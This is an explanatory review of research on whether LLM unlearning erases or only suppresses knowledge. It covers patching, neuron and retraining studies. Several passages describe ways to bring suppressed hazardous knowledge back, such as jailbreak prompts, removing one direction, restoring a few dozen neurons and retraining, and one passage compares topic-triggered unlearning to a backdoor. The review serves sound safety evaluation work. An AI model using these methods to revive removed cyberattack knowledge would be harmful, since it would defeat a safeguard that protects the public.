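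Hong, Yu and colleagues then used several fine-tuning methods to make the models forget each concept. For comparison, they also damaged the concept vector by adding noise and then running gradient ascent on that vector alone. The table gives the results for LLaMA. Token overlap is the number of tokens in the vector's top list both before and after unlearning, divided by the number in either list. Answer similarity is a BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with the model's earlier answers, so a score of 1 means the answers did not change.

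| Method | Token overlap | Distance the vector moved | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a penalty on other changes in output | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
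| The same, training only the value vectors | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| Deliberate damage to the concept vector | 0.022 | 6.429 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Two lists of 200 tokens with an overlap of 0.98 share about 198 tokens. In OLMo the overlap was slightly lower, between 0.959 and 0.971. In both models, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.999 for every fine-tuning method. Deliberate damage moved the LLaMA vectors more than 500 times as far as any of these methods did.

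Deliberately damaging the vectors also shows that they affect the model's answers. Changing a single vector, less than 0.001% of the model's weights, cut the similarity of answers about the concept to 0.462, whereas damaging a random concept vector left it close to 1. Fine-tuning changed the answers even more but barely changed the vectors. The researchers infer that fine-tuning suppresses the stored knowledge rather than erasing it.

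The tiny distances do not show that training spared the value vectors in particular. The training used Adam, a standard optimiser that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At the learning rates the researchers tried for LLaMA, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, a vector of 4,096 numbers can move by roughly 0.0006 to 0.003 per step. The value vectors would therefore have moved very little wherever the important changes were, and the study does not report how far the keys or the attention weights moved for comparison. The token lists are better evidence, since they show that the readable content of the value vectors survived.

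One row of the table also makes it harder to equate value vectors with storage and coefficients with access. In that run, training could change only the value vectors, not the keys or the attention weights. The answers about the concept still changed greatly, with a similarity of 0.245. Small edits to many other value vectors must have caused this, because the concept vector hardly changed. Such edits alter the residual stream, which alters the coefficients in later layers. A changed coefficient therefore doesn't prove that training changed the keys or left the value vectors alone.

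### Lower coefficients on intact vectors

If unlearning makes a stored vector harder to reach, the vector's coefficient should fall. Hong, Yu and colleagues measured the coefficients for ten concepts in LLaMA, using ten questions on each. The concept vector's average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Other neurons in the same layers had average coefficients close to zero in all three models.

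These drops are direct evidence that unlearning reduced access to stored content. DPO cut the coefficient by 43% and gradient difference cut it by only 14%, yet gradient difference changed the answers at least as much. The drop in this one neuron's coefficient can hardly explain all the forgetting under gradient difference, so other neurons or other parts of the model must have changed too.

The team also tried jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Two hand-written jailbreaks raised the coefficient to about 3.1 after gradient difference and about 2.1 after DPO, and some of the forgotten answers returned. They had much the same effect on the original model, raising its coefficient from 2.50 to 3.34 and 3.58. So these prompts increase the use of the concept vector in any version of the model, and they may bring back an answer by overpowering a block that is still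 there. A third attack put a long Wikipedia passage about the concept into the prompt, so the answers could have come from the passage.

Hong, Yu and colleagues chose concepts with a clear, concentrated trace in the MLP layers, which limits how far their results extend. They acknowledge that unlearning may have removed related information from weights they did not examine. A concept vector is also less specific than a fact. A vector that promotes *Harry*, *Hog* and *wand* links words from the novels, but it may not encode that Ron Weasley is Harry's friend. Even so, the conference version, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that existing methods mostly suppress concept vectors when the model runs.

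### Damage to unrelated answers

In behavioural tests, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning also affected knowledge and abilities unrelated to the forgotten concept. They consider this an inevitable result of how the methods work. Every answer passes through the last layers, so a change there can easily affect answers outside the forget set.

In the companion study, the similarity between LLaMA's answers before and after fine-tuning was 0.169 to 0.303 for unrelated concepts, only slightly higher than for the forgotten concept. In OLMo, the similarity was sometimes higher for the forgotten concept. After gradient difference, for example, it was 0.148 for the forgotten concept and 0.059 for unrelated ones.

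These scores overstate the loss of knowledge because BLEU compares wording, so a correct answer in different words also loses points. But the unlearned models clearly did not behave like copies of the original with one topic missing.

Broad damage is consistent with claim C, but it is equally consistent with aggressive training having weakened the model's abilities in general. Only the pattern of losses could distinguish these explanations, and the companion study compared each concept with only five others and did not grade them by similarity.

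### How a copied state can supply the answer

The main objection to the patching experiment is about where the restored answer comes from. Suppose unlearning had erased the link between Beats Music and Apple by overwriting value vectors in layer 10 of a 32-layer model. In the original model, the residual stream carries information about Apple from layer 10 onwards. A neuron in layer 31 responds to this information by firing with a coefficient of 5, and its value vector raises the score of the token "Apple". In the unlearned model, layer 10 no longer supplies the information, so the neuron's coefficient is 0.

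The value vector in layer 31 is intact in both models, because the unlearned model must still be able to produce the word "Apple" in text about fruit and computers. If an experimenter copies the coefficient of 5 into the unlearned model, the answer comes back. The repair gets a high recovery score even though the fact is gone from the weights, because the copied coefficient supplied the answer.

Restoring a value vector brings back only what one layer stores, while copied coefficients reflect more of the original model's computation the later the layer is. Copied coefficients should therefore recover more than restored value vectors, and recover the most in the last layers, whether or not the facts survive unlearning.

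Parameter restoration does not have this problem, because it copies no activations from the original model into the run. If unlearning had overwritten the value vectors in a few neighbouring layers, restoring the old ones should have recovered part of the answer. Hong and colleagues observed poor recovery, which is evidence against that kind of erasure and is more relevant to claim A than the success of restoring the coefficients.

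It does not rule out every kind of erasure. Hochman and colleagues found that retrieval usually takes several layers, so erasure might extend over more layers than the experimenter restores at once. Unlearning might also have overwritten facts in the keys or the attention heads, which keep their new weights when the experimenter restores only the value vectors.

An answer can also come from the recipient. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives a clear example in small models after ordinary fine-tuning. The models learned facts about countries from plain statements. They could complete such a statement but could not give the same fact when the prompt was formatted as a list. Copying the internal state at the end of a statement prompt into the list prompt made them produce the right answer.

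The copied state did not need to contain the fact. In one set of runs, a state from a statement about a different fact restored at least 99.4% of the answers at every layer tested. The state at the end of "The weather today is", a prompt that names no country, restored at least 98.9%. A random vector of the same length restored none. The recipient must already have had the facts, and the copied state supplied only some general signal about how to continue.

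If something similar happened in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model kept its facts, as they concluded. But the copied coefficients may instead have contained the answer, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether the unlearned model kept its facts. An ordinary patch from the original model to the unlearned one cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Patching into a model that never learned the fact

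*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a new unlearning method, but it begins with a patching experiment that the researchers call hijacking. To find out what a copied state carries, they patched it into a recipient model that had never learned the fact and so could not contribute it.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the fictitious authors in TOFU to get the target model, which corresponds to the original model in an unlearning experiment. They fine-tuned a second copy on all but 5% of the authors to get the reference model. They then gave both models the same question about one of the omitted authors, along with the part of the answer before the token under test. At one layer, they replaced the reference model's state at the last position with the target model's state, then ran the reference model's remaining layers.

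The reference model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own and all of them with the copied state. It could guess many tokens without help because an answer such as "The author's full name is Hina Ameen" repeats part of the question before giving the name. But it had never seen the names, so the information it needed to predict the other 39% must have come from the single copied vector.

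Kim and colleagues divide the production of an answer into formation, in which a model works out the next token from the question, and readout, in which the remaining layers turn the result into output scores. They define the boundary between the two separately for each token:

boundary(x) = the earliest layer ℓ at which R(hₖ(x)) = t for every layer k ≥ ℓ

x is the question with the answer so far, t is the correct next token, hₖ(x) is the target model's state at layer k, and R(hₖ(x)) is the token that the reference model ranks first when it continues from that state. The condition must hold at all later layers so that a brief, accidental success does not count.

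Success at the last layer is almost guaranteed, because the reference model only has to convert the state into scores. But success starts earlier, at an intermediate layer that varies widely from token to token. The target model has usually finished forming the answer by the time it reaches its last layers.

The experiment shows that the later layers can read out an answer without any training on the relevant facts. This may not hold for every model, because the two models here probably represent information in very similar ways, having started from the same weights and learned the same question format.

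### Consequences for the 2024 conclusion

The TULIP result confirms the objection to late patches. If patching in a state from beyond the boundary makes even a model that never learned the fact answer correctly, then a correct answer from an unlearned model after the same patch is not evidence that it retains the fact.

Kim and colleagues copied the whole residual stream, while Hong and colleagues copied MLP coefficients, so the correspondence is not exact. The formula for an MLP layer suggests that it would hold for late coefficients too. Two models with the same parent have nearly the same late value vectors, so the same coefficients would produce nearly the same output in both. Copying late coefficients into a reference model would test this directly, but neither paper reports that control.

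The boundary also affects how to interpret a finding about the last layers. If an unlearned model still forms "Apple" in its middle layers and only lowers the coefficients that would express it in the last layers, the block acts on readout, so claim A is true and claim B is false. If unlearning instead disturbs an earlier step, the model never forms "Apple", and the low coefficients in the last layers are only a consequence of that earlier change. The 2024 patches give the same result in both cases.

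Some of TULIP's other results support the emphasis on late layers. Gradient difference and NPO normally apply their forget loss at the output, where it can change every layer. Kim and colleagues instead applied the same losses at each token's estimated boundary. Scores on facts the models were supposed to keep rose from 0.797 to 0.944 for gradient difference and from 0.859 to 0.945 for NPO. The reference model scored 0.943. Kim and colleagues conclude that preserving the readout layers is the key to preserving general ability. The figures come from one run per method, but they suggest that ordinary unlearning interferes with readout and that this causes much of the damage to unrelated answers.

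The two experiments also used different kinds of facts. The model learned them during fine-tuning in TULIP and during pre-training in the 2024 study. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, a benchmark study of 28,600 facts, found that the two kinds responded differently to unlearning, and that an extra round of fine-tuning on the forget data made the forgetting smoother and more stable. The boundary may therefore be in a different place for facts from pre-training, but the logical point about patches applies to both kinds.

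The table shows what a restored answer can establish in each design.

| Source of the copied state | Recipient | What a restored answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, same question | Unlearned model, as in Hong and colleagues | The answer was in the copied state or in the recipient |
| Original model, same question | Reference model, as in Kim and colleagues | The answer was in the copied state |
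| A prompt that does not involve the fact | A model that learned the fact, as in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* | The answer was in the recipient |
| A prompt that does not involve the fact | Unlearned model | The fact survived unlearning |
| Unlearned model, same question | Reference model | The unlearned model still forms the answer |

None of these three studies used either design in the last two rows, which give the most direct evidence on whether facts survive unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) does build an auditing score from patches involving an original, a reference and an unlearned model.

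### The standing of claims A, B and C

Claim A, that the facts survive, is still well supported for the methods in these studies, although the coefficient patches should no longer count as evidence for it. Restoring the value vectors did not bring back answers, which is evidence against local erasure, and the concept vectors kept their content. Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments, in which held-out facts returned, are stronger evidence than either of these findings.

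A few of TULIP's sample answers show, without any patching, that a fact survived unlearning. One TOFU question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. The correct answer is an invented name, Hina Ameen. The reference model answers "Anaya Jehangir". A model unlearned with RMU still gives the correct name, and one unlearned with NPO writes it as "HinaAmeen". Kim and colleagues suggest that output-based methods such as NPO suppress only the tokens of the original answer, so a reply that begins with different words can still produce the name. The paper presents only three such questions, and in the other two the NPO model does not reveal the name.

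There is less evidence for claim B, that unlearning changed retrieval. The strongest is the lower coefficients on intact concept vectors, particularly the 43% drop after DPO. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* adds that models unlearned by gradient ascent still recognise the forget data and treat it as a signal to behave differently. Their internal representations follow a distinct pattern whenever that data is in the input. This suggests a learned reaction to the topic more than an absence of knowledge, but recognising a topic takes less information than answering questions about it. The reaction could also begin after the answer forms, in which case it would not be a change to retrieval. Neuron-level studies from 2026 examine this more closely, one method at a time.

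These experiments left claim C, that the changed pathway is shared, largely untested. The damage to unrelated answers is compatible with it, and TULIP shows that readout is general enough to work for facts a model never learned. But a general readout stage would be shared even if unlearning had blocked each fact separately at an earlier point. A test of claim C would have to check whether one change blocks many facts, and neither the 2024 patching experiments nor the TULIP experiment checked this.

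## Do all unlearning methods block answers in the same way?

The patching experiments of 2024 covered two models and traced the forgetting to their last layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied a much wider range of methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November. They compared 23 public checkpoints of unlearned models (saved copies of their weights) with the original models, neuron by neuron. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

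Unlearning methods hide knowledge in two main ways. Some make the model disrupt its own computation whenever a text concerns the forbidden topic. Others let the answer form and suppress it shortly before the output. Most of the figures appear in two press reports on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) from China and Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) from Argentina.

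### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

Shone and Dunlap tested the checkpoints on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. It contains 1,987 of the 3,668 questions that Li and colleagues published, each with four possible answers.

In the standard test, the prompt lists the answers under the letters A to D, and the model's choice is the letter it gives the highest probability. Guessing yields 25%. 凤凰网 reports that some of the unlearned checkpoints scored close to that, so by this test, unlearning had removed their knowledge of the subject.

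The second test drops the letters. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer after the question. For an answer made of the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, that probability is a product:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Of the 23 checkpoints, 14 still ranked the right answer first among the four options on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

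The two tests can give different results because choosing a letter also requires the model to match what it has retrieved to one of the listed options and name that option's label. A model that has lost this skill and answers "A" to everything scores about 25%, whatever its weights contain. The standard prompt also includes four pieces of cybersecurity text, which might set off a topic-triggered block more strongly than the question alone.

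Ranking can also detect a preference too weak to affect what the model writes. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 8% and each of three wrong answers 2%, and unlearning divides all four probabilities by 1,000. The model will almost never write any of these answers, but the right one still ranks first.

However, a count of 14 out of 23 needs a baseline. A model that had never learned any cybersecurity would rank the right answer first 25% of the time only if all four answers sounded equally plausible. The wording of multiple-choice questions often hints at the answer, and such questions will be more common among those the original model got right than among the rest. If wording alone settled 30% of the questions the original model got right and this model guessed on the others, it would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. A checkpoint at 52% would then count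 among the 14 but give little reason to think that the facts survived, while a checkpoint at 80% would be hard to explain unless they had.

The ranking also does not measure how dangerous the checkpoints are. Infobae points out that Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack.

### What a single neuron contributes

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron in an unlearned model has a counterpart at the same position in the same layer of the original. An experimenter can compare how strongly the two activate on the same text and what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Its value vector sets the direction of its output, and the context determines the coefficient that scales it.

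Many researchers had stopped studying single neurons because the same neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), addresses this by examining what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

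Facts, by contrast, each depend on many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers intervened on the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. So a model that has really lost a fact may give a plausible substitute and continue writing normally, whereas several unlearned models behave quite differently.

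### Disruption triggered by the topic

In one family of checkpoints, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, according to Infobae, but remain weak on other text. Their output acts as noise that disrupts the computation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates on a particular trigger, in this case the topic. The methods that score best on the standard test produce checkpoints in this family.

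The design of the benchmark helps explain that success. Unlearning methods train on a collection of cybersecurity texts, the forget corpus, but the test questions may be about facts that don't appear in those texts. For example, a test might have 100 questions, all of which the original model answers correctly, and the forget corpus might cover only 20 of them. A method that erased exactly the facts in the corpus would leave the model with the other 80 answers and about five lucky guesses, a score of 85%. A method that taught the model to fail on anything about cybersecurity would lower the score to 25%, so the first method would look like a failure even though it erased everything in the corpus. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a technique that really erased the dangerous information might not do well on current tests.

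The RMU loss rewards a topic switch directly. Its forget term is zero if the state h equals the random target vector s·u on hazardous text, and its retain term is zero if h equals the original state h₀ on everything else. Both conditions hold if

h(x) = h₀(x) + g(x) · (s·u − h₀(x))

where g(x) equals 1 on hazardous text and 0 elsewhere. No individual fact appears in this formula. The model has only to recognise the topic, and a handful of neurons that fire on cybersecurity text and write in the direction u would go a long way towards that.

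An added vector can prevent a correct answer without changing the weights that store it. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Suppose the useful content has length 10 and the added vector is noise of length 50, at right angles to it. The total length is √(10² + 50²), or about 51, so after rescaling the useful content has only about a fifth of its former strength. Its match with every key shrinks by the same factor, and the noise also matches some keys by chance. The later layers would still work as before if the noise were removed.

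### Noise in the residual stream under RMU

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already found such a mechanism in one model. They describe the work as a few days' exploration. They compared Zephyr-7B with the RMU version released by Li and colleagues, which was meant to have lost hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. When asked about either subject, the RMU model produced repeated words and blank lines.

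Its internal states on such questions resembled those of the original model until layer 8. There they suddenly became much longer, and from that layer on they pointed in very different directions. The RMU loss had targeted these layer 8 states. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that the model injects a large random vector into the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise does little.

They then estimated the injected direction for each of the two subjects and removed both from the model's states. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. If unlearning had cut a score from 60% to 30%, for example, recovering 71% of the loss would raise it to about 51%.

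If training had minimized the RMU loss perfectly, the state on hazardous text would be exactly s·u, the same vector for every question. Later layers would have no information about the question to use, and removing the vector could not bring back any answers. Removing it did bring back many, so training must have added the noise to the original content without replacing all of it.

Even without the noise, the unlearned model's answers sometimes differed from the original model's. It responded to one question by saying coherently that no such fact was known, though the original had answered it. Arditi and Chughtai call this remaining loss deep unlearning. The code for RMU trains only the value vectors in the MLP layers, and they suggest that neurons that fire on hazardous text may have had useful value vectors, which training then shifted towards the noise.

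Whether that amounts to erasure depends on how the vectors changed. If training only added noise along u to a value vector v, the new vector is v + a·u for some number a. Deleting everything along u then restores v, except for any small part of v that already lay along u. If training instead turned v towards u and shrank or changed v's other components, the deletion cannot restore them. Only the second change would explain the missing answers, and it would mean that stored content was lost.

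The deep part could also be partly leftover noise. Arditi and Chughtai estimated each direction as an average over a set of prompts, so if the noise varies from question to question, some of it would survive the removal and continue to disrupt the answers. Their preliminary experiments on their own hypothesis were inconclusive, so their percentages are best taken as a lower limit on how much knowledge the RMU model kept.

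### Suppression near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR make up the other family. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that omits the comparison to the original model. During training, TAR simulates attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back into the model, so that the forgetting will withstand them.

In these checkpoints, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it at the end. 凤凰网 reports that the neurons that suppress the answer were already active on all kinds of text, and that unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or up to hundreds of times under TAR.

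A neuron that fires on every text cannot single out cybersecurity, so the damage should reach other text too. Infobae reports that it does for this family of methods, whereas the topic-triggered methods largely preserve general performance. Hong, Yu and colleagues also used gradient ascent and NPO, and their study found broad damage to LLaMA's unrelated answers, which is consistent with this.

Such a neuron can make an answer improbable without disturbing its rank. The last layer computes the score of a token t as wₜ · x, where x is the residual stream and wₜ is a fixed vector for that token. If a neuron adds an extra amount c of its value vector v, the score changes by

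c · (wₜ · v)

leaving aside the rescaling of the stream. This amount depends on the token but hardly on the question, because the neuron fires on everything. When the four possible answers consist of similar kinds of words, they lose or gain about equally, and the right one stays ahead. Two answers made of very different tokens could change places, though, even if the model had retrieved the right one without difficulty.

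The difference between the families matters for claim B, that unlearning changes how a model retrieves a fact. Flooding the residual stream at layer 8 disrupts retrieval itself, whereas a late block affects only readout. Many papers attribute failed unlearning to a disturbed retrieval pathway, an explanation that would then fit RMU better than gradient ascent or NPO.

That conclusion depends on how well one can recognise a half-finished answer inside a model. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a tool that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, to translate neurons' outputs into words the model is likely to say. If an answer becomes visible in the middle layers, the model has probably retrieved it. But a partial signal that favours "Apple" over other companies without determining the answer could look similar. A more direct check would be to pass the unlearned model's middle-layer states to a reference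 model, as Kim and colleagues did with states from a model that had kept its facts.

Neither family simply refuses to answer the way a chat model declines a dangerous request. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream controls refusals. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for such a direction in WMDP biology checkpoints from six methods, including RMU and NPO. Only one checkpoint, from a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction, and removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%. Learned refusal may therefore be a third kind of block, but it does not appear to be common among these methods.

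### Restoring a few dozen neurons

If a small group of neurons blocks the answers, restoring those neurons to their earlier state should bring the answers back. Shone and Dunlap tested this on several checkpoints. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons, which matches Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336 neurons). Restoring a few dozen of them, roughly one in 10,000, returned some of the suppressed correct answers to first place, 凤凰网 reports. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

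Hong and colleagues' repairs were ambiguous because the coefficients they copied from the original model might have contained the answer. This is less of a concern in the topic-triggered family. The overactive neurons fired only weakly on cybersecurity text before unlearning, so restoring them mostly means reducing their activity, and a few dozen nearly inactive neurons can hardly supply the answers to many different questions. In the late-suppression family, the neurons were already active before unlearning, but on every kind of text, so they too are unlikely to store particular facts.

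The small number of neurons restored is another reason to think that the restoration removes a block. Erasing a fact such as the author of a novel required changing dozens or hundreds of neurons, and different facts depend on different sets of neurons. If unlearning had erased hundreds of facts this way, reversing a few dozen changes could have repaired only a few of them. As with removing a single direction, this argument is strong only if many answers return.

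The random control rules out that restoring any few dozen neurons is enough to bring the answers back. But unlearning probably changed most of the 460,000 neurons very little, so restoring a random few dozen would barely change the model. A stronger control would restore a different group of neurons that had changed as much as the chosen ones. If that brought back no answers, we could be more confident that the chosen neurons have a special role.

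### Removing one direction from K-FADE and CUT

Shone and Dunlap also studied how unlearning shifts the model's internal state as a whole. On cybersecurity questions, the state moves in a consistent direction. When they removed only this direction for K-FADE and CUT, two other unlearning methods, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%, according to 凤凰网.

As in the toy example, removing one direction cannot supply a different answer to each question, so this result is stronger evidence than the 2024 coefficient patches that the facts survived.

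The recovery is about as large as the one Arditi and Chughtai found for RMU. If 100% is full recovery, a rise from 32–47% to 72–84% closes 47% to 76% of the gap, depending on which starting value goes with which result. For RMU the figures were 45% and 71%. The comparison is rough because Arditi and Chughtai used standard WMDP scores, while Shone and Dunlap ranked the answer texts. Neither K-FADE nor CUT is among the four methods in the late-suppression family. A topic-triggered block would produce a shift that appears on cybersecurity questions.

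The answers that did not return could be permanently lost. The edit could also have removed them, because it deletes anything useful that lies along the same direction. Where the original model scored the right answer only slightly above a wrong one, any small change to the weights could reverse their order.

### The other nine checkpoints

Nine of the 23 checkpoints did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions their original models got right. A strong enough block will also scramble the order of the four answers, because ranking happens at the output, after any noise or suppression has taken effect, so this result doesn't establish that the facts were erased.

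The K-FADE and CUT results suggest that at least two of the nine methods kept most of the answers and only hid them better. Before the direction was removed, the K-FADE and CUT checkpoints ranked the right answer first on 32% to 47% of questions. Afterward, they did so on well over half. This reading assumes that the percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, in which case both methods fell short of half before the removal and so are among the nine.

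The others could be erasure, stronger blocking, or general damage to the model, such as the catastrophic collapse that gradient ascent can cause. A low rank does not distinguish between these. An edit that brought the answers back would show that they had survived, but a failed edit would not show that they had been erased. The study covers only particular models and methods, so, as Inc. Russia notes in its report on the post, it does not prove that complete removal is impossible.

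### Late layers in five languages

WMDP tests knowledge from pre-training, while TOFU tests facts about invented authors, which a model learns only in fine-tuning. Using TOFU, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about late layers in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated the benchmark from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B the facts in one language, made them unlearn two authors (TOFU's 1% split, with 20 questions per author) in the same language or another, and then asked about those authors in all five languages.

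They mainly used DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. A separate language model scored each reply for agreement with the true answer, on a scale up to 100. The table shows averages for Qwen over five forget sets, with questions in the language Qwen had learned the facts in.

| Language of the facts and questions | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in that language | Change after unlearning in English |
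|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −90 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 |

Unlearning in English hid about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet with English, but very little of what it had learned in Russian or Chinese. This dependence on script suggests that unlearning acted on something closer to the written form of the answer. Erasing facts from a store shared by all languages should have lowered the score in all four.

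Alternatively, the store may never have been fully shared. After learning the facts in Chinese, the model scored only 8 on the same questions in English, so training it to answer "I don't know" in English may have had nothing to block. Yet the model did almost as badly in English on facts it had learned in Turkish, scoring 11, and unlearning in English still removed more than half of the Turkish score. Poor access in English therefore can't be the whole explanation. A general habit of answering "I don't know" could also have spread more easily between languages with the same alphabet.

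Xiang and colleagues compared internal states layer by layer before and after unlearning to locate the change. Multilingual models tend to represent a question similarly in their middle layers, whatever language it is asked in, and to move to a particular language only towards the end. Unlearning left this shared representation largely intact in the early and middle layers and mainly altered the later layers.

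Most of the damage is therefore near the output, as in Shone and Dunlap's late-suppression family. However, the comparison measures how closely the languages agree with one another, not whether the answer is present. A German and an English question about an author's birthplace could still have matching representations after the model had lost the birthplace. DPO is also especially likely to produce a late block, because a model can satisfy the DPO objective by retrieving the answer and then saying "I don't know". RMU, whose loss applies to an early layer, disturbs the model from that layer onwards. So the location of the block seems to depend a good deal on where in the model the training loss is applied.

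Xiang and colleagues then tested whether the late change was hiding the answers. They took the average difference between each model's internal states before and after unlearning, and used it to steer the unlearned model back as it ran, without further training. This single direction recovered 90% of the unlearned knowledge in Gemma and 50% in Qwen, and it worked across languages. As with K-FADE and CUT, one direction worked for many questions, so the recovered facts must have survived in the weights. The facts that Qwen did not recover may be gone, or unlearning may have blocked them in ways that vary from question to question and that no single direction could undo.

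## Is the blocked pathway shared by many facts?

Patching and neuron studies show where a block acts, but they provide less evidence about claim C, that many facts depend on the blocked part of the retrieval pathway. Retraining tests this claim more directly, because if relearning some forgotten facts also brings back others, the two groups must have something in common.

### Recovery of held-out facts

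Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each forget set had five groups of 157 questions, four for retraining (T) and one for testing (V). The model unlearned the facts from plain sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact, not just the model's ability to recall it in one format.

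They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%. Their measure of success compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy on V of the retrained original model

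| Dataset | Where the model learned the facts | Gradient difference | RMU | Random incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Pre-training | at least 88% | at least 88% | at least 88% |
| MMLU | Pre-training | at least 88% | at least 88% | at least 88% |
| WMDP without overlapping questions | Pre-training | at least 88% | at least 88% | at least 88% |
| Random birthdays | Fine-tuning | below 35% | high | below 35% |

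A model that knows nothing still has a recovery rate above zero because it can guess. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so if the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then correspond to a score of about 70%, which closes 83% of the gap between guessing and the original score.

For the pre-trained facts, that is still a large recovery, and the model could hardly have learned the answers from T. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The retraining must have changed something that the model also uses to answer the questions in V.

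The MMLU result suggests that this common element can extend across subjects. Deeb and Roger sorted MMLU into ten broad categories that share little information. They made the model forget five, then retrained it on four of those, which brought back answers in the fifth. Retraining is unlikely to have worked by restoring a general ability to answer questions, because accuracy on the retained material had barely fallen.

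Weak unlearning does not explain the recovery either. On the questions about years, retraining on T still restored high accuracy on the held-out facts even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

### Recovery from a block on individual facts

Recovery does not prove that unlearning made one shared change. In the toy memory, retraining also restored facts that had been blocked separately, because their questions overlapped. Deeb and Roger tested a similar case in a language model, using invented names with random birth years.

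They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so unlearning could not overwrite the weights trained on the birthdays. The retain set contained other invented birthdays. The people to forget and the people to remember did not differ by topic, so the model had to distinguish them by name.

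After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore find surviving facts even if unlearning suppresses them selectively, so it is good evidence for claim A and weaker evidence for claim C.

Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. High recovery is therefore evidence against the facts being blocked in completely separate places. But it could result from either one shared block or many individual blocks that occupy the same layers and weaken together under retraining.

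### Low recovery of fine-tuned facts

When unlearning could change all the layers, the recovery rate for the random birthdays stayed below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, but was high for RMU. Both low rates are close to what erasure would produce, because a model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T.

Separate blocks could also produce these results. But retraining worked well when frozen layers protected the stored birthdays and failed when gradient difference could change those layers, so erasure is the more likely explanation. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the second experiment used MMLU questions as its retain set instead of other birthdays.

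Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. Experiments on invented facts, including those in TOFU, may therefore overstate how thoroughly the same method removes knowledge learned in pre-training. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of invented facts, and the result was sensitive to small flaws in it. They recovered the unlearned information when the dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, but not after they replaced the duplicates.

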